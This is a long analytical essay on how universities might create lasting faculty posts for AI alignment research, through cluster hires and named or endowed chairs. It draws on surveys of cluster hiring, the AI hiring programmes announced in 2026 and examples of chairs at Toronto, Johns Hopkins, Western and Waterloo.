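Petra might have got her job through a cluster hire, in which a university recruits several faculty around one theme, often into different departments. A cluster usually has three to eight members, so a university could hire a computer scientist, a philosopher and a lawyer within a year or two, each on the tenure track in their own department.

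### Who chooses the theme

The University of Wisconsin–Madison started the first large cluster-hiring programme in the late 1990s. It had hired nearly 150 people in 48 clusters by about 2015, or roughly three per cluster, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Faculty Cluster Hiring for Diversity and Institutional Climate*. At least 84 American universities have tried cluster hiring.

In a cluster hire, the central administration usually sets the theme or picks it from faculty proposals, and departments then compete for posts that fit. Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) is hiring AI faculty this way. WashU's *AI faculty search underway* (2026) reports that the university consulted more than 150 of its faculty about the plan, which has four themes. Departments in Arts & Sciences had until 15 October 2026 to propose a search under one of them, according to WashU's *AI Faculty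 Cluster Hire*. An advisory council to the dean reviews the proposals and sends those it endorses to the provost's level.

A committee of 11 faculty members reviews WashU's applications. They come from seven schools, including law, design and public health, and only two are engineers. To be hired, an alignment researcher therefore has to fit a theme that other people chose, interest a department in her own field and make her work clear to a committee of mostly non-specialists.

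Advocates of cluster hiring argue that departments tend to replace a departing professor with someone similar, which makes them slow to take up new subjects. Defenders of the disciplines dispute this, but the worry seems fair for alignment, because few departments have an alignment professor to replace. Universities also hope that clusters will win federal grants for problems that need several disciplines, such as climate change. Some universities use clusters to make the faculty more diverse.

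Bloom, Curran and Brint (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Cluster Hiring Initiatives in U.S. Research Universities*, suggest less lofty reasons for cluster hiring. A university can look up to date by announcing a wave of hires in an important new field, whether or not the new people work together. Cluster hiring also gives administrators a larger say in what the university studies. These motives matter to an alignment candidate because a theme a provost picked for its publicity value could be out of fashion by the time she comes up for tenure.

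### What 199 cluster hires reported

Bloom and colleagues, sociologists at the University of California, Riverside, believed theirs was the first survey to cover many cluster hires across several universities and fields. They sent questionnaires to 509 tenure-track faculty and received 199 usable responses (39%) from 20 universities. Most respondents were assistant professors, and 34 were in big data, the cluster theme closest to AI. The sociologists also interviewed 18 administrators and cluster leaders at nine of the universities.

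Many of the clusters barely functioned as groups. About 60% of respondents said their cluster had no agreed research agenda, 57% said it had no intellectual leader, and 58% said nobody in it could translate between the disciplines. Some 62% spent less than a tenth of their time collaborating with other members, and 23% did not collaborate with them at all. A respondent from an arts cluster wrote, "I have never met anyone else hired in my cluster."

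However, most respondents were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, and 56% agreed that joining the cluster had improved their careers. A cluster can apparently help its members even if they don't work as a team. That may be enough for an alignment professor who already has collaborators elsewhere and mainly needs a permanent job.

Bloom and colleagues then looked for features associated with greater satisfaction. Their satisfaction score combined seven answers, including respondents' views of the joint research, the mentoring and how long the group would last. With other factors held constant, respondents who reported a shared agenda scored about half a standard deviation higher than those who did not, and those who reported a translator between disciplines scored about 0.4 of a standard deviation higher. Adequate laboratory space was also associated with higher scores, but not statistically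 significantly once the analysis included how the group was organised. Having a recognised leader made no clear difference, nor did a respondent's gender, race or rank.

Benefiting from a cluster may lead members to report a common agenda, rather than the reverse, so giving each cluster an agenda might not help. The sociologists looked more closely at ten groups with at least four respondents. In six of them, only one or two members benefited much, and those members typically said the group had a common agenda, while others in the same group disagreed or were unsure. Reporting an agenda may therefore partly reflect being at the centre of the group's work.

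Three of the other four groups had hardly worked together, and in two of these most respondents said that the group no longer existed. Only one group, in big data, was fairly cohesive. It was apparently at Penn State. Times Higher Education's *US ‘cluster hiring’ failing to meet promise, says study* (2020) reports that the researchers singled out Penn State for its careful planning and later named it with the university's permission.

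At Penn State, research institutes and departments share the cost of each hire and agree in writing how much of the person's time each will get. Deans and department heads must approve the plan, and new groups receive seed grants. Eyrich (2020) reports in *How cluster hiring at U.S. research universities has fared* that the university sometimes identifies people it wants years in advance, and that it creates clusters only in areas where it already has an advantage over other universities. Restricting clusters to such areas is sensible, but it would exclude alignment at most universities, which have no group to build on. Even careful planning did not always work, since a materials cluster, apparently also at Penn State, was one of the six that mainly benefited one or two people.

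Administrators at four of the nine universities said they did nothing to encourage collaboration after the new faculty arrived. At one university, as many as 75 new faculty had no laboratory to move into. An alignment cluster could have the same problem with computing power if the university recruited five people who needed GPUs before buying the machine they were expected to share.

Tenure rules also discouraged cluster members from working together. Departments typically kept control of tenure decisions, and one respondent in advanced materials said everyone followed their own department's rules "to survive", so nobody was interested in joint research. In an alignment cluster, the philosopher would be writing her six journal articles for tenure and the computer scientist his conference papers, even if their offices were on the same corridor.

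### Whether the people and the programmes last

The survey measured collaboration and did not follow people through tenure, so it can't show how many stayed. Even a happy and productive cluster could disappear if its members all joined companies. Bloom and colleagues left the hires' publications and research impact to a separate paper.

Some older evidence on whether such programmes survive is discouraging. Duke University launched 13 interdisciplinary initiatives in the early 1990s, and only two still existed five years later. The University of Southern California pulled back from its own initiatives of the mid-1990s because many had failed to come together. These programmes were broader than a modern cluster hire, and some of the professors involved may have stayed after they ended. For alignment, that would be a partial success, because the university would keep the people even without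 the programme's name and budget.

In unpublished dissertation chapters from 2016, the education researcher Eliza Evans found some evidence that Stanford University faculty hired specifically for interdisciplinary teams won tenure at a lower rate than those hired by departments in the usual way, and that others on such teams were more likely to leave the university. Bloom and colleagues, who cite the chapters, give no figures, and the evidence comes from one unusually prestigious university. But the result is plausible and fits the later interviews by Mäkinen and colleagues, whose team included Evans.

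The study of economists that found no significant tenure penalty for interdisciplinary research may not contradict this. Those economists worked in economics departments and could do as much interdisciplinary research as they thought safe. A cluster hire has less choice, because the university recruited her to do interdisciplinary work. If her department wanted the extra post more than her subject, she could spend six years among colleagues who never chose to hire in alignment.

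Universities seem to think much harder about recruiting clusters than about keeping them. *Cluster hires without retention efforts will not diversify the academy* (2025) criticises the lack of attention to what happens after hiring. That paper is about clusters meant to increase diversity, but the same is true of the AI programmes below, which advertise how many people they will hire but rarely explain how they plan to keep them.

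Cluster programmes also depend on the administrators who start them. At one university in the Riverside interviews, a president who had backed cluster hiring left, and the next president had other priorities. At two others, faculty opposition helped push out the provosts in charge. Their successors reduced or ended the programmes, and one university removed every reference to cluster hiring from its website. Tenured professors would have kept their jobs, but when one left, no one in the provost's office had much reason to insist on a replacement in the same subject.

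### AI clusters in 2026

Several American universities are now recruiting AI faculty in large numbers. None of the nine programmes in the table below is devoted to alignment or to AI safety more broadly, so an alignment researcher would have to be hired under a related theme.

WashU probably offers the best opening. One of its four themes is the governance of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It is looking for people who can model how groups of these agents behave and people who study the laws and institutions needed to oversee them. Someone who tests whether a group of AI agents still does what its designers intended could reasonably apply.

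Ohio State has divided its planned hires into three cohorts: foundational AI, applied AI, and responsible AI and cybersecurity. An alignment researcher who works on protecting models from attack would suit the responsible AI and cybersecurity cohort, and a theorist might fit the foundational one. Neither description mentions alignment, and the university could fill both cohorts without hiring anyone who works on it.

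The responsible AI label is a poor guide elsewhere too. The University of Utah's *One-U RAI Cluster Hires Program* has "responsible AI" in its name, but its themes are the environment, health care, and teaching and learning. The University of Maryland's *UMD Hiring 40 Faculty Members for AI Institute* requires new faculty to have a strong research interest in accessibility, sustainability, social justice or learning. A philosopher who asks whose values an AI system should follow could present this work as social justice research much more easily than a computer scientist who studies whether models deceive their users.

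Other programmes focus mainly on using AI in other subjects. *$50 million gift to advance UChicago research and support faculty in AI* describes funding for University of Chicago scholars who apply computational thinking in their own disciplines. Penn State's next round of hiring covers AI and materials, AI and health, and the foundations of AI, according to McIlwain (2026) in *ICDS announces 26 co-hires in support of AI initiatives*. The University at Albany's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* spreads posts across fields from education to homeland security. Rice University is recruiting across disciplines and also wants to lead in responsible AI (*Rice University Launches Universitywide AI Initiative With 75 Faculty Hires*, 2026). UW–Madison, where large-scale cluster hiring began, has created a whole college for computing and AI and expects many of the college's new faculty to hold joint appointments.

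In the table, a dash marks missing evidence.

| University | Planned posts | Announced money | Announced hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | 100 over five years | – | –; first group due in autumn 2026 |
| WashU | More than 30 over three years | – | –; more than 500 applications by November 2026 |
| University of Maryland | 40 | More than $100 million over ten years for the whole institute | First 5 in February 2026 |
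| UAlbany | 27 | $5.2 million towards the hires | 18 |
| University of Utah | Three or four clusters over three hiring cycles | – | At least 1 |
| University of Chicago | 20 | $50 million given; nearly $200 million sought | – |
| Penn State | Several years of hiring | – | 26 by October 2026 |
| Rice | 75 | – | – |
| UW–Madison | 50 | $100 million in gifts and more than $50 million a year from the university | – |

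The seven universities with a fixed target plan more than 340 posts between them, although some of Chicago's money may go to keeping professors it already has. If even 3% of the posts went to alignment researchers, that would be about ten people, which is a lot for a field with so few professors. It is too early to say whether this will happen.

The publicly named hires give little sign so far that cluster hiring brings in alignment faculty. The University of Maryland (2026) describes its first five hires' research in some detail. Yu Gan works on medical images, Ritwik Gupta on computer vision, Yulin Hswen on digital data and public health, and Swati Srivastava on the political power of technology companies. The closest to alignment is Ilaria Canavotto, an assistant professor of philosophy who uses logic and decision theory to study how AI systems make decisions. Her work could help someone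 specify what an AI system ought to do, but the university presents it as research on logic, AI and law.

Three of the five already had associate professorships elsewhere. Gupta was a postdoc at Berkeley before he got his post in computer science, and Canavotto had been a postdoc at Maryland since 2021. A cluster can evidently move a temporary researcher into the permanent faculty, which is what an alignment postdoc on soft money would hope for.

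Albany names 15 of its 18 new faculty and gives their departments but not their research topics. Two are in computer science and one is in philosophy. Thirteen are assistant professors, so most still have to get tenure. Utah's first announced hire is He Yin. No one on these three lists is described as an alignment researcher, but Albany's list is too brief to rule out that some are.

Some job advertisements come closer to alignment. One on the National Society of Black Engineers' careers site is for a cluster of tenured or tenure-track faculty. The university wants AI systems that understand risks, act responsibly and resist manipulation. This overlaps with alignment, but the main theme is AI grounded in human knowledge, such as scientific theories and legal constraints. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence* sought several people in AI security or in trustworthiness,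 explainability and fairness. An alignment researcher who works on explaining models could have applied without changing her research.

New programmes with "safety" or "cohort" in their descriptions do not always create faculty lines. New York's new AI safety centre at Binghamton University is to bring together more than 80 researchers (Keswani, 2026). Researchers who join a centre usually keep the jobs they already have. The University of Arizona (2026) invited applications for a "cohort" of AI leadership roles that last two years, go to existing faculty and have no effect on tenure.

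### What a permanent post protects

A tenure-track post is better than the two- and three-year contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute. A cluster also spreads the risk of losing people. At the 64% promotion rate in Kaminski and Geisler's study, a university with a single alignment hire would have a 36% chance of losing her before promotion. With four hires and the same odds for each, it would have a less than 2% chance of losing all four and about an 86% chance of keeping at least two.

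This optimistically assumes that people leave for unrelated reasons. Four of the eight professors in the career records had worked for Anthropic, and a company that wanted one member of an alignment cluster might well want the others. Friends in a small group may also follow each other. Still, some of the cluster's members would probably stay, and they could supervise the students of anyone who left.

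The protection is much weaker once a post becomes vacant. Suppose a university hires four alignment researchers, in computer science, philosophy, law and political science, and the philosopher leaves after eight years. Her department asks to refill the line, but by then it has also lost its only specialist in ancient philosophy, and nobody else can teach the required course on Plato and Aristotle. The department would have a good reason to hire someone in that field instead. If the other three departments made similarly reasonable choices when their posts became vacant, the university would still have four permanent posts but no alignment faculty.

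A written promise could prevent this, for example by returning any vacant line to the alignment theme for its first 15 years. Penn State's agreements, as Bloom and colleagues describe them, cover how a professor divides her time between two units but not her replacement. Departments would probably resist such a promise, and reasonably so, since nobody knows which alignment questions will matter in 2040 and a university can keep a subject going long after it stops being useful.

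Teaching might be a less contentious way to protect the subject. Maryland expects its institute's faculty to teach in new AI degree programmes. If one of those degrees required a course on alignment, the university would need someone to teach it after the first professor left. But it could give the course to a lecturer or an AI professor from another specialty, so the teaching might continue even if the research stopped.

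Ohio State also ties its hiring to teaching, presenting the 100 posts as a way to sustain its "AI Fluency" programme, which aims to make every student able to use AI in their own subject. Walter Carter, the president who announced the posts, has since left, but his successor, Ravi Bellamkonda, helped to launch the programme when he was provost, as McCullough recounts in *From iPads to AI*. This makes a sudden reversal less likely than at the universities in the Riverside study.

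Alignment won't necessarily be a priority. When asked about AI safety in September 2026, Bellamkonda first said the best way to moderate AI was to give people democratic access to it and teach more of them to use it, according to WVXU's *Ravi Bellamkonda discusses AI, student entrepreneurship* (2026). He also pointed to the university's Center for Responsible AI Governance, which studies AI safety and regulation. An alignment researcher could find colleagues there.

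### Who pays when the first money runs out

The source of the money affects how long a department will want a cluster hire. At Utah, the responsible AI initiative supports the salary, while the initiative, the university's academic affairs office and the home department each pay a third of the basic start-up package. The new professor can get tenure only in the department. The research institute she is shared with can comment at reviews but can't vote on tenure. If the initiative stopped paying around the time of her tenure decision, the department would have the same incentive to deny her tenure that Lampkin suspected in his own case at Maryland.

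Albany's $5.2 million for 27 posts comes to about $190,000 each. If the state paid that every year, it could support the posts indefinitely, but a single payment would cover only a year or two of salaries and benefits. Wisconsin's new college looks safer, because the university plans to spend more than $50 million a year on it in addition to the gifts. A college also has its own dean and budget, and would be much harder for a new provost to close than a hiring programme.

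Universities can also run out of money partway through a cluster hire. One cluster leader told Bloom and colleagues that the university was about to start a third round of hiring when the 2008 financial crisis hit. The university had to return $120 million to the state, which used up some of the money already set aside and disappointed many people. Professors hired in the first two rounds presumably kept their posts, but some of the colleagues they expected may never have been hired.

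It is much less clear how the hiring freezes and budget cuts of 2025 and 2026 have affected the current AI plans. Maryland had announced only five of its 40 hires by February 2026, but this could simply reflect a long recruitment schedule. WashU, Rice and Penn State were advertising or announcing AI posts in October or November 2026, and Wisconsin opened its new college in July. Universities therefore seem willing to keep hiring in AI while research money is short, but they may not fill all the posts they have promised. This is especially uncertain at Ohio State, whose plan runs for five years.

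Protecting AI posts could also make them unpopular. Some deans in the Riverside interviews felt that clusters had taken money that their own schools needed. If a philosophy department loses two posts to budget cuts and gains one in AI, the members who will later vote on the new colleague's tenure may blame her for the provost's decision.

An alignment post is most at risk if its holder leaves during a hiring freeze. The department may have to wait two or three years to hire again, while other professors retire and leave more gaps in its teaching. By then the provost who wanted the cluster may have left, and the department will be hiring one person to fill several gaps.

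## What do named chairs secure for the field?

An endowed chair is a named professorship funded wholly or partly by the yearly income from a permanent fund. Its main attraction is that the money keeps coming in whoever runs the university, which can protect an alignment post from a hiring freeze or a change of provost. But some named chairs have no permanent fund, and even an endowed one may go to a professor the university already employs.

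### New posts, added money and term chairs

Permanently adding an alignment researcher is expensive because the donor has to endow a post that the university would not otherwise have. Endowing a chair for an existing professor, who gets a title and some extra money, costs less. At Simon Fraser University, for example, the income from an endowed professorship can supplement the holder's salary or cover research expenses. Under the University of Texas System's *Rule 60202*, the institution sets the holder's salary and the endowment may pay a reasonable part of it. A donor can also pay for a term chair, a named professorship that lasts a fixed number of years.

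Some chair titles are fairly cheap. Under the University of Maine System's *Section 711 Named Chairs and Professorships* (1969), last revised in 2015, a donor can create a named chair with an endowment of $1 million. Gifts of $50,000 a year also qualify if the donor has provided for them in an estate plan. Neither amount would come close to covering the full cost of a professor.

The University of Toronto has several chairs that matter to alignment. Under its *Policy on Endowed and Limited Term Chairs, Professorships, Distinguished Scholars* (2010), an endowed chair has a permanent fund, while a limited-term chair depends on a gift that the university spends over at least five years. The faculty or school that hosts the chair must cover any shortfall. The university can endow a limited-term chair if enough money arrives during the term.

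The holder of a chair at Toronto, endowed or not, has two appointments, according to the University of Toronto's *Endowed Chairs, Professorships, Distinguished Scholars, and Program Initiatives* (2023). One is an academic post, usually with tenure, and the other is the chair itself, normally for five years and renewable once. A professor can therefore lose an endowed chair and keep her job, and a five-year appointment doesn't show whether the chair's funding is permanent.

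Toronto may also ask a donor for more than the standard amount if the chair would add a post outside the faculty's hiring plan. A donor who pays the standard amount can't assume that the university will have more professors than it had already planned.

### What a fund pays each year

Universities spend only a small percentage of an endowment each year so that the rest can grow with prices. NACUBO, an association of university finance officers, reports average payout rates between 4.0% and 4.8% for every year from 2015 to 2024, which average about 4.5% over the decade. The average for the 2025 fiscal year was 4.9% in its latest survey, which covered 657 institutions.

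At 4.5%, a fund of $3 million yields $135,000 a year. That would probably pay most or all of the salary and benefits of an assistant professor of philosophy, with little left for students or computing. The same amount would be a weak offer to a senior computer scientist whom companies also want to hire. A fund of $20 million yields $900,000 a year, enough for a senior professor and a group of postdocs and doctoral students. Krueger expected to use about $1 million a year at Cambridge, so $900,000 is roughly what an ambitious alignment professor might spend.

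The income also has to keep up with salaries. In NACUBO's survey, endowments earned an average of 6.6% a year over the 25 years to 2025. After a 4.5% payout, about 2% is left for growth. If professors' salaries rose by 3% a year, the share of a salary that the fund covers would fall by about a quarter over 30 years, and at Toronto the faculty would have to pay the difference.

A donor could instead spend the $3 million over five years, at $600,000 a year, which is more than four times the endowment income. This is the obvious choice for a donor who expects transformative AI before 2032, because an endowment meant to last for centuries would spend too little in the next five years to have much influence. The decision is harder for a donor with longer timelines, because a university that uses term money to hire a tenured professor must pay her itself once the money runs out. Western University's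 *Board of Governors, June 24, 1999* (1999) states that, for term professorships, the faculty must commit the resources for any promise, such as tenure, that outlasts the gift.

### Which chairs exist

In the table, a dash marks missing evidence. The amounts for Canadian chairs are in Canadian dollars.

| Chair | Kind | Known money | Subject in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Distinguished Professorship, Johns Hopkins (Hadfield) | Apparently a new post | – | AI alignment and governance |
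| Schwartz Reisman Chairs, Toronto (Grosse and Duvenaud) | Five-year title added to existing posts | – | Technology and society |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | Research money added to a university post | – | AI |
| O'Donovan Chair, Waterloo | Five-year title and research money added to an existing post | $100,000 a year | Trustworthy AI |
| Chair in ethics and technology, Western | Endowed; apparently a new post | $3 million fund | Ethics and technology |
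| Hinton Chair, Toronto | Endowed; new post | $20 million, perhaps not all endowed | AI |
| Marshall Chair, Sofia University | – | – | AI alignment and consciousness research |

Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who was the first director of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, holds the clearest example of an alignment chair. Hadfield (2024) announced that she was joining Johns Hopkins University on 1 July, in a new school of government and in computer science. Her *Bio* gives her title as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance. These professorships began with a $350 million gift from the businessman Michael Bloomberg in 2013, part of which was meant to create 50 posts for people with cross-disciplinary expertise, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

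Johns Hopkins used the programme to recruit someone from another university, so this was probably a new post and not just a title. But the programme is for cross-disciplinary research in general, and alignment is presumably in the title because Hadfield works on it. If she left, the university could use the professorship to hire someone in another field, such as malaria research.

Sofia University is the only other university in the table with "alignment" in a chair's title. It has a 50-year tradition in transpersonal psychology, which studies spiritual and transcendent experience. In March 2026 it made Gordon Montgomery the first Marshall Chair for AI Alignment and Consciousness Research, a position supported mostly by the philanthropist Tim Marshall. The aim is for artificial superintelligence to align with "transpersonal human wisdom and flourishing". The planned research covers transcendent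 states and synchronicity, through practices such as meditation, breathwork and dreamwork.

Some of this bears on what AI should be aligned to, but few machine-learning researchers would consider it alignment research. A count of alignment chairs by title would include Sofia's and miss the two that Grosse and Duvenaud hold at Toronto.

Western University's chair looks more promising for someone who works in two fields, because the departments of computer science and philosophy share it. The university matched a $1.5 million gift from investor Tim Duncanson to create a $3 million endowment, which it says will fund the position permanently. The chair is funded at $135,000 a year, so the departments may have to add their own money to attract a senior person. Its subject is ethics and technology, so an expert on privacy would qualify as easily as an alignment researcher. Mark Daley, the university's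 chief AI officer, welcomed the chair but said he was not an "AI Doomer".

Toronto's Hinton Chair has far more money. Google gave $10 million and the university matched it. If the university endowed all $20 million, the income would be $900,000 a year. However, some of the money may not be endowed. The University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence* mentions both "substantial endowed support" and additional funds, and *Google gives University of Toronto $10M for new AI role* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes the $20 million as the budget of a scientific group. If only half were endowed, the permanent income would be $450,000 a year.

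The Hinton Chair will bring another researcher into the computer science department, but not necessarily one who works on safety. Although Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, now campaigns about its dangers, the chair in his name could go to someone who spends her career making models more capable. U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI* lists faster medical diagnoses, safer transport and smarter use of natural resources among the chair's goals. Google's *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto* emphasises fundamental research driven by curiosity.

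Georgetown University received a similar gift of $13.7 million from a couple for an endowed chair in AI research and teaching, according to The Hoya, its student newspaper. At the same rate, that would yield about $617,000 a year. A donor who wanted to endow an alignment chair in computer science might therefore need much more than Western's $3 million, though two examples don't establish a typical amount.

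The University of Waterloo's chair funds research by a professor whose post was already in the department's budget. *New O’Donovan Chair to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025) reports that Amir-Hossein Karimi, an assistant professor of engineering, gets $100,000 a year for research over five years. His laboratory's work includes "human-aligned" decision-making. The $500,000 total could pay for the experiments an assistant professor needs to win tenure.

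Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs as part of Canada's national AI strategy, are similar. They provide "long-term, dedicated funding" for research and student training, according to Law Times' *U of T Law professor Gillian Hadfield named Canadian Institute for Advanced*. They can help a university recruit someone from abroad, but the recruit also needs a university post. Krueger became a CIFAR chair in 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. His leave from Montreal came the next year.

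One person can hold several of these titles. Hadfield had a CIFAR chair as well as her Schwartz Reisman Chair, and Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield* still listed the CIFAR chair after her move to Johns Hopkins. Grosse and Duvenaud also each hold a CIFAR chair, so between them they have four named chairs in two ordinary faculty posts, which existed before any of the chairs.

### Who gets the chair when the holder leaves?

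Hadfield was Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society before Grosse and Duvenaud. *Appointment of Professor Gillian Hadfield as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute* (Goel and Regehr, 2019) gives the end of her term as 30 June 2024. *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* (University of Toronto) reports that the university then appointed Grosse and Duvenaud for five years each. This might suggest that an endowment continued to fund the chair after its first holder's term.

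That may not be what happened. The University of Toronto's *Annual Report* (2020) on newly approved chairs lists the Schwartz Reisman Chair, approved in March 2019, as a limited-term chair. The university's lists for 2022–23, 2023–24 and 2024–25 include no new Schwartz Reisman chair. The university might have created a second chair before 2022–23, and it can convert a limited-term chair to an endowed one without further approval. It might also be paying two people from what remains of the original gift. The title and presumably the donors are the same, but there is no good evidence of a shared endowment.

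Alignment remained the subject when the holders changed, even though "technology and society" could mean almost anything. Two computer scientists who work on alignment succeeded a legal scholar who also works on it. The institute's priorities probably explain this more than the title does. David Lie, who became director at the same time, wanted Toronto to be the main place in Canada, and perhaps the world, for AI safety research. When the present terms end in 2029, a director with other interests could prefer a historian of technology.

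The change did not give Toronto two more alignment professors, because Grosse and Duvenaud were already associate professors of computer science there. Hadfield's professorship in law and management was separate from her chair. Those two faculties would presumably decide whether to replace her, and they might want someone in another field, such as tax or accounting.

Still, the chairs may have helped Toronto. Both men were working at Anthropic when they were appointed, and a university can offer a title with some research money to someone a company would like to employ full-time. Duvenaud came back that autumn, but outsiders cannot tell whether the chair affected his decision.

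### Would the university have done it anyway?

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports making AI safety a respected academic field. A commenter called Steven shared that goal but objected to endowed professorships in AGI safety (AGI is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do). He suspected that a university would "happily take the money", spend it on whatever its professors would have done anyway, and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs.

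He contrasted this with paying for a particular project led by a particular professor, such as Russell or Steinhardt. A donor can judge such a project on its merits and compare it with projects outside universities.

The University of Toronto's rules forbid the most blatant version of what Steven feared. Under its *Donations, Provostial Guidelines on* (2021), the university must use a designated gift for its stated purpose, and most gift terms are public. A donor who had paid for alignment research could reasonably complain if the chair's holder designed computer chips. But a purpose such as "safe and trustworthy AI" covers so much ordinary machine learning that many professors could honestly describe their work that way without changing it.

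A university can also follow the terms exactly and still do no more alignment research than before. Suppose it already pays an alignment professor $200,000 a year, and a donor endows a chair that covers $135,000 of this. The donor's money goes to alignment, as agreed, but the department can now spend $135,000 of its own money on something else, perhaps a specialist in databases, and the alignment professor gains only a title. The donor could avoid this by requiring an additional post, or by restricting the gift to research costs that nobody was paying before.

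Toronto refuses gifts with conditions that would compromise academic freedom, so a donor who pays for research on how to shut down AI systems can't stop the professor from concluding that the problem is a distraction. That is how it should be, since outsiders wouldn't trust her findings otherwise. Toronto does expect chairholders to develop the chair's field, and it reviews their performance at the end of each term. It could take the chair away from a professor who had abandoned the subject, but if she had tenure she would keep her post, and the faculty would need to find another post for an alignment researcher.

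Steven's objection is most convincing for a chair's second holder. Toronto does not let donors influence hiring except through its established process, and the original donor may have died by then. A chair's subject can also change. Waterloo describes its chair in trustworthy AI as an update of the older Val O'Donovan Chair. That update brought money to AI safety, but another in 20 years could move the money to a different subject.

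In the Schwartz Reisman case, Toronto gave its chairs to people who were already doing the work, as Steven would have predicted, but that work was alignment. A weakness of his own proposal is that a grant for Russell's project ends with the project and gives Berkeley no reason to replace Russell. A project grant is probably better for a donor who mainly wants more alignment research in the next five years. An endowed chair makes more sense for a donor who wants an additional professor and can accept that the university will choose that professor's successor.

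### What kept law and economics going

American law schools used donors' money to help build law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to the study of legal rules. The conservative John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at many of the leading schools. The field carried on after the foundation closed in 2005.

One likely reason is that the programmes were inside ordinary law schools. Their professors could teach contracts or property, which law schools must teach whether or not a donor is interested. The field also produced enough scholars to give a school a choice when a post fell vacant. One of them, Hadfield, has degrees in law and economics, held a named chair in law alongside a professorship in economics at the University of Southern California, and has been president of the Canadian Law and Economics Association.

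An alignment professor in computer science can teach machine learning, and one in philosophy can teach ethics, so the first condition is achievable. The second is harder to meet. If an alignment chair fell vacant in 2030, many of the best candidates would probably be at companies, and a search committee might find stronger applicants in another area of AI. Doctoral students trained now could matter more to that search than the wording of the gift.

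### Donors and their influence

Donors have the most influence over a chair at the beginning, when they and the university agree on its subject. The University of Toronto seeks gifts only for priorities that its provost has approved, which limits donors' influence. But a university can approve many more priorities than it can pay for, and donors then decide which ones get chairs.

A large donor may also sit on the university's governing bodies. The University of Toronto's *The Gerald Schwartz & Heather Reisman Foundation* records that Schwartz served on the Governing Council and on its Planning and Budget Committee, which receives the yearly list of new chairs. Reisman advised two deans. There is no sign that either interfered in an appointment, though a dean might well hesitate to disappoint donors of $100 million.

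Company money raises a more serious problem for alignment, because a chair's holder may study the company's own products. Besides funding the Hinton Chair, Google gave the University of Toronto nearly $1 million in 2019 towards a research chair in machine learning. Donald Harrison, Google's president for global partnerships, has endowed a chair in AI and technology in the law faculty, according to Law Times' *Google partnerships head creates AI and technology chair at U of T*. Its first holder, Anthony Niblett, could write about laws that affect Google.

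Toronto's rules would protect Niblett if he criticised the company. They do less to protect job candidates from a cautious hiring committee, whose members might quietly prefer someone who had never called Google reckless. This is speculation, but Toronto keeps its searches confidential, so an outsider would find such a preference very hard to detect.

Philanthropists are the main alternative, and there are few of them. In January 2026 the foundation Good Ventures, which had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, gave US$700,000 for Hinton's public work on AI safety, roughly a tenth of Google's gift for the Hinton Chair. In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), Hinton said that philanthropists were funding most AI safety work, while companies put 99% of their investment into making models smarter.

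An endowment makes a professor less dependent on these few funders once the gift is complete. The fund keeps paying even if the donor loses interest, changes strategy or dislikes the professor's conclusions. The holder of a term chair needs someone to renew the money in five years, which gives her a reason not to annoy the donor. But endowing a post takes a much larger gift than most safety funders make for a single person. If Toronto had put the US$700,000 from Good Ventures into an endowment, it would have yielded about US$31,500 a year.
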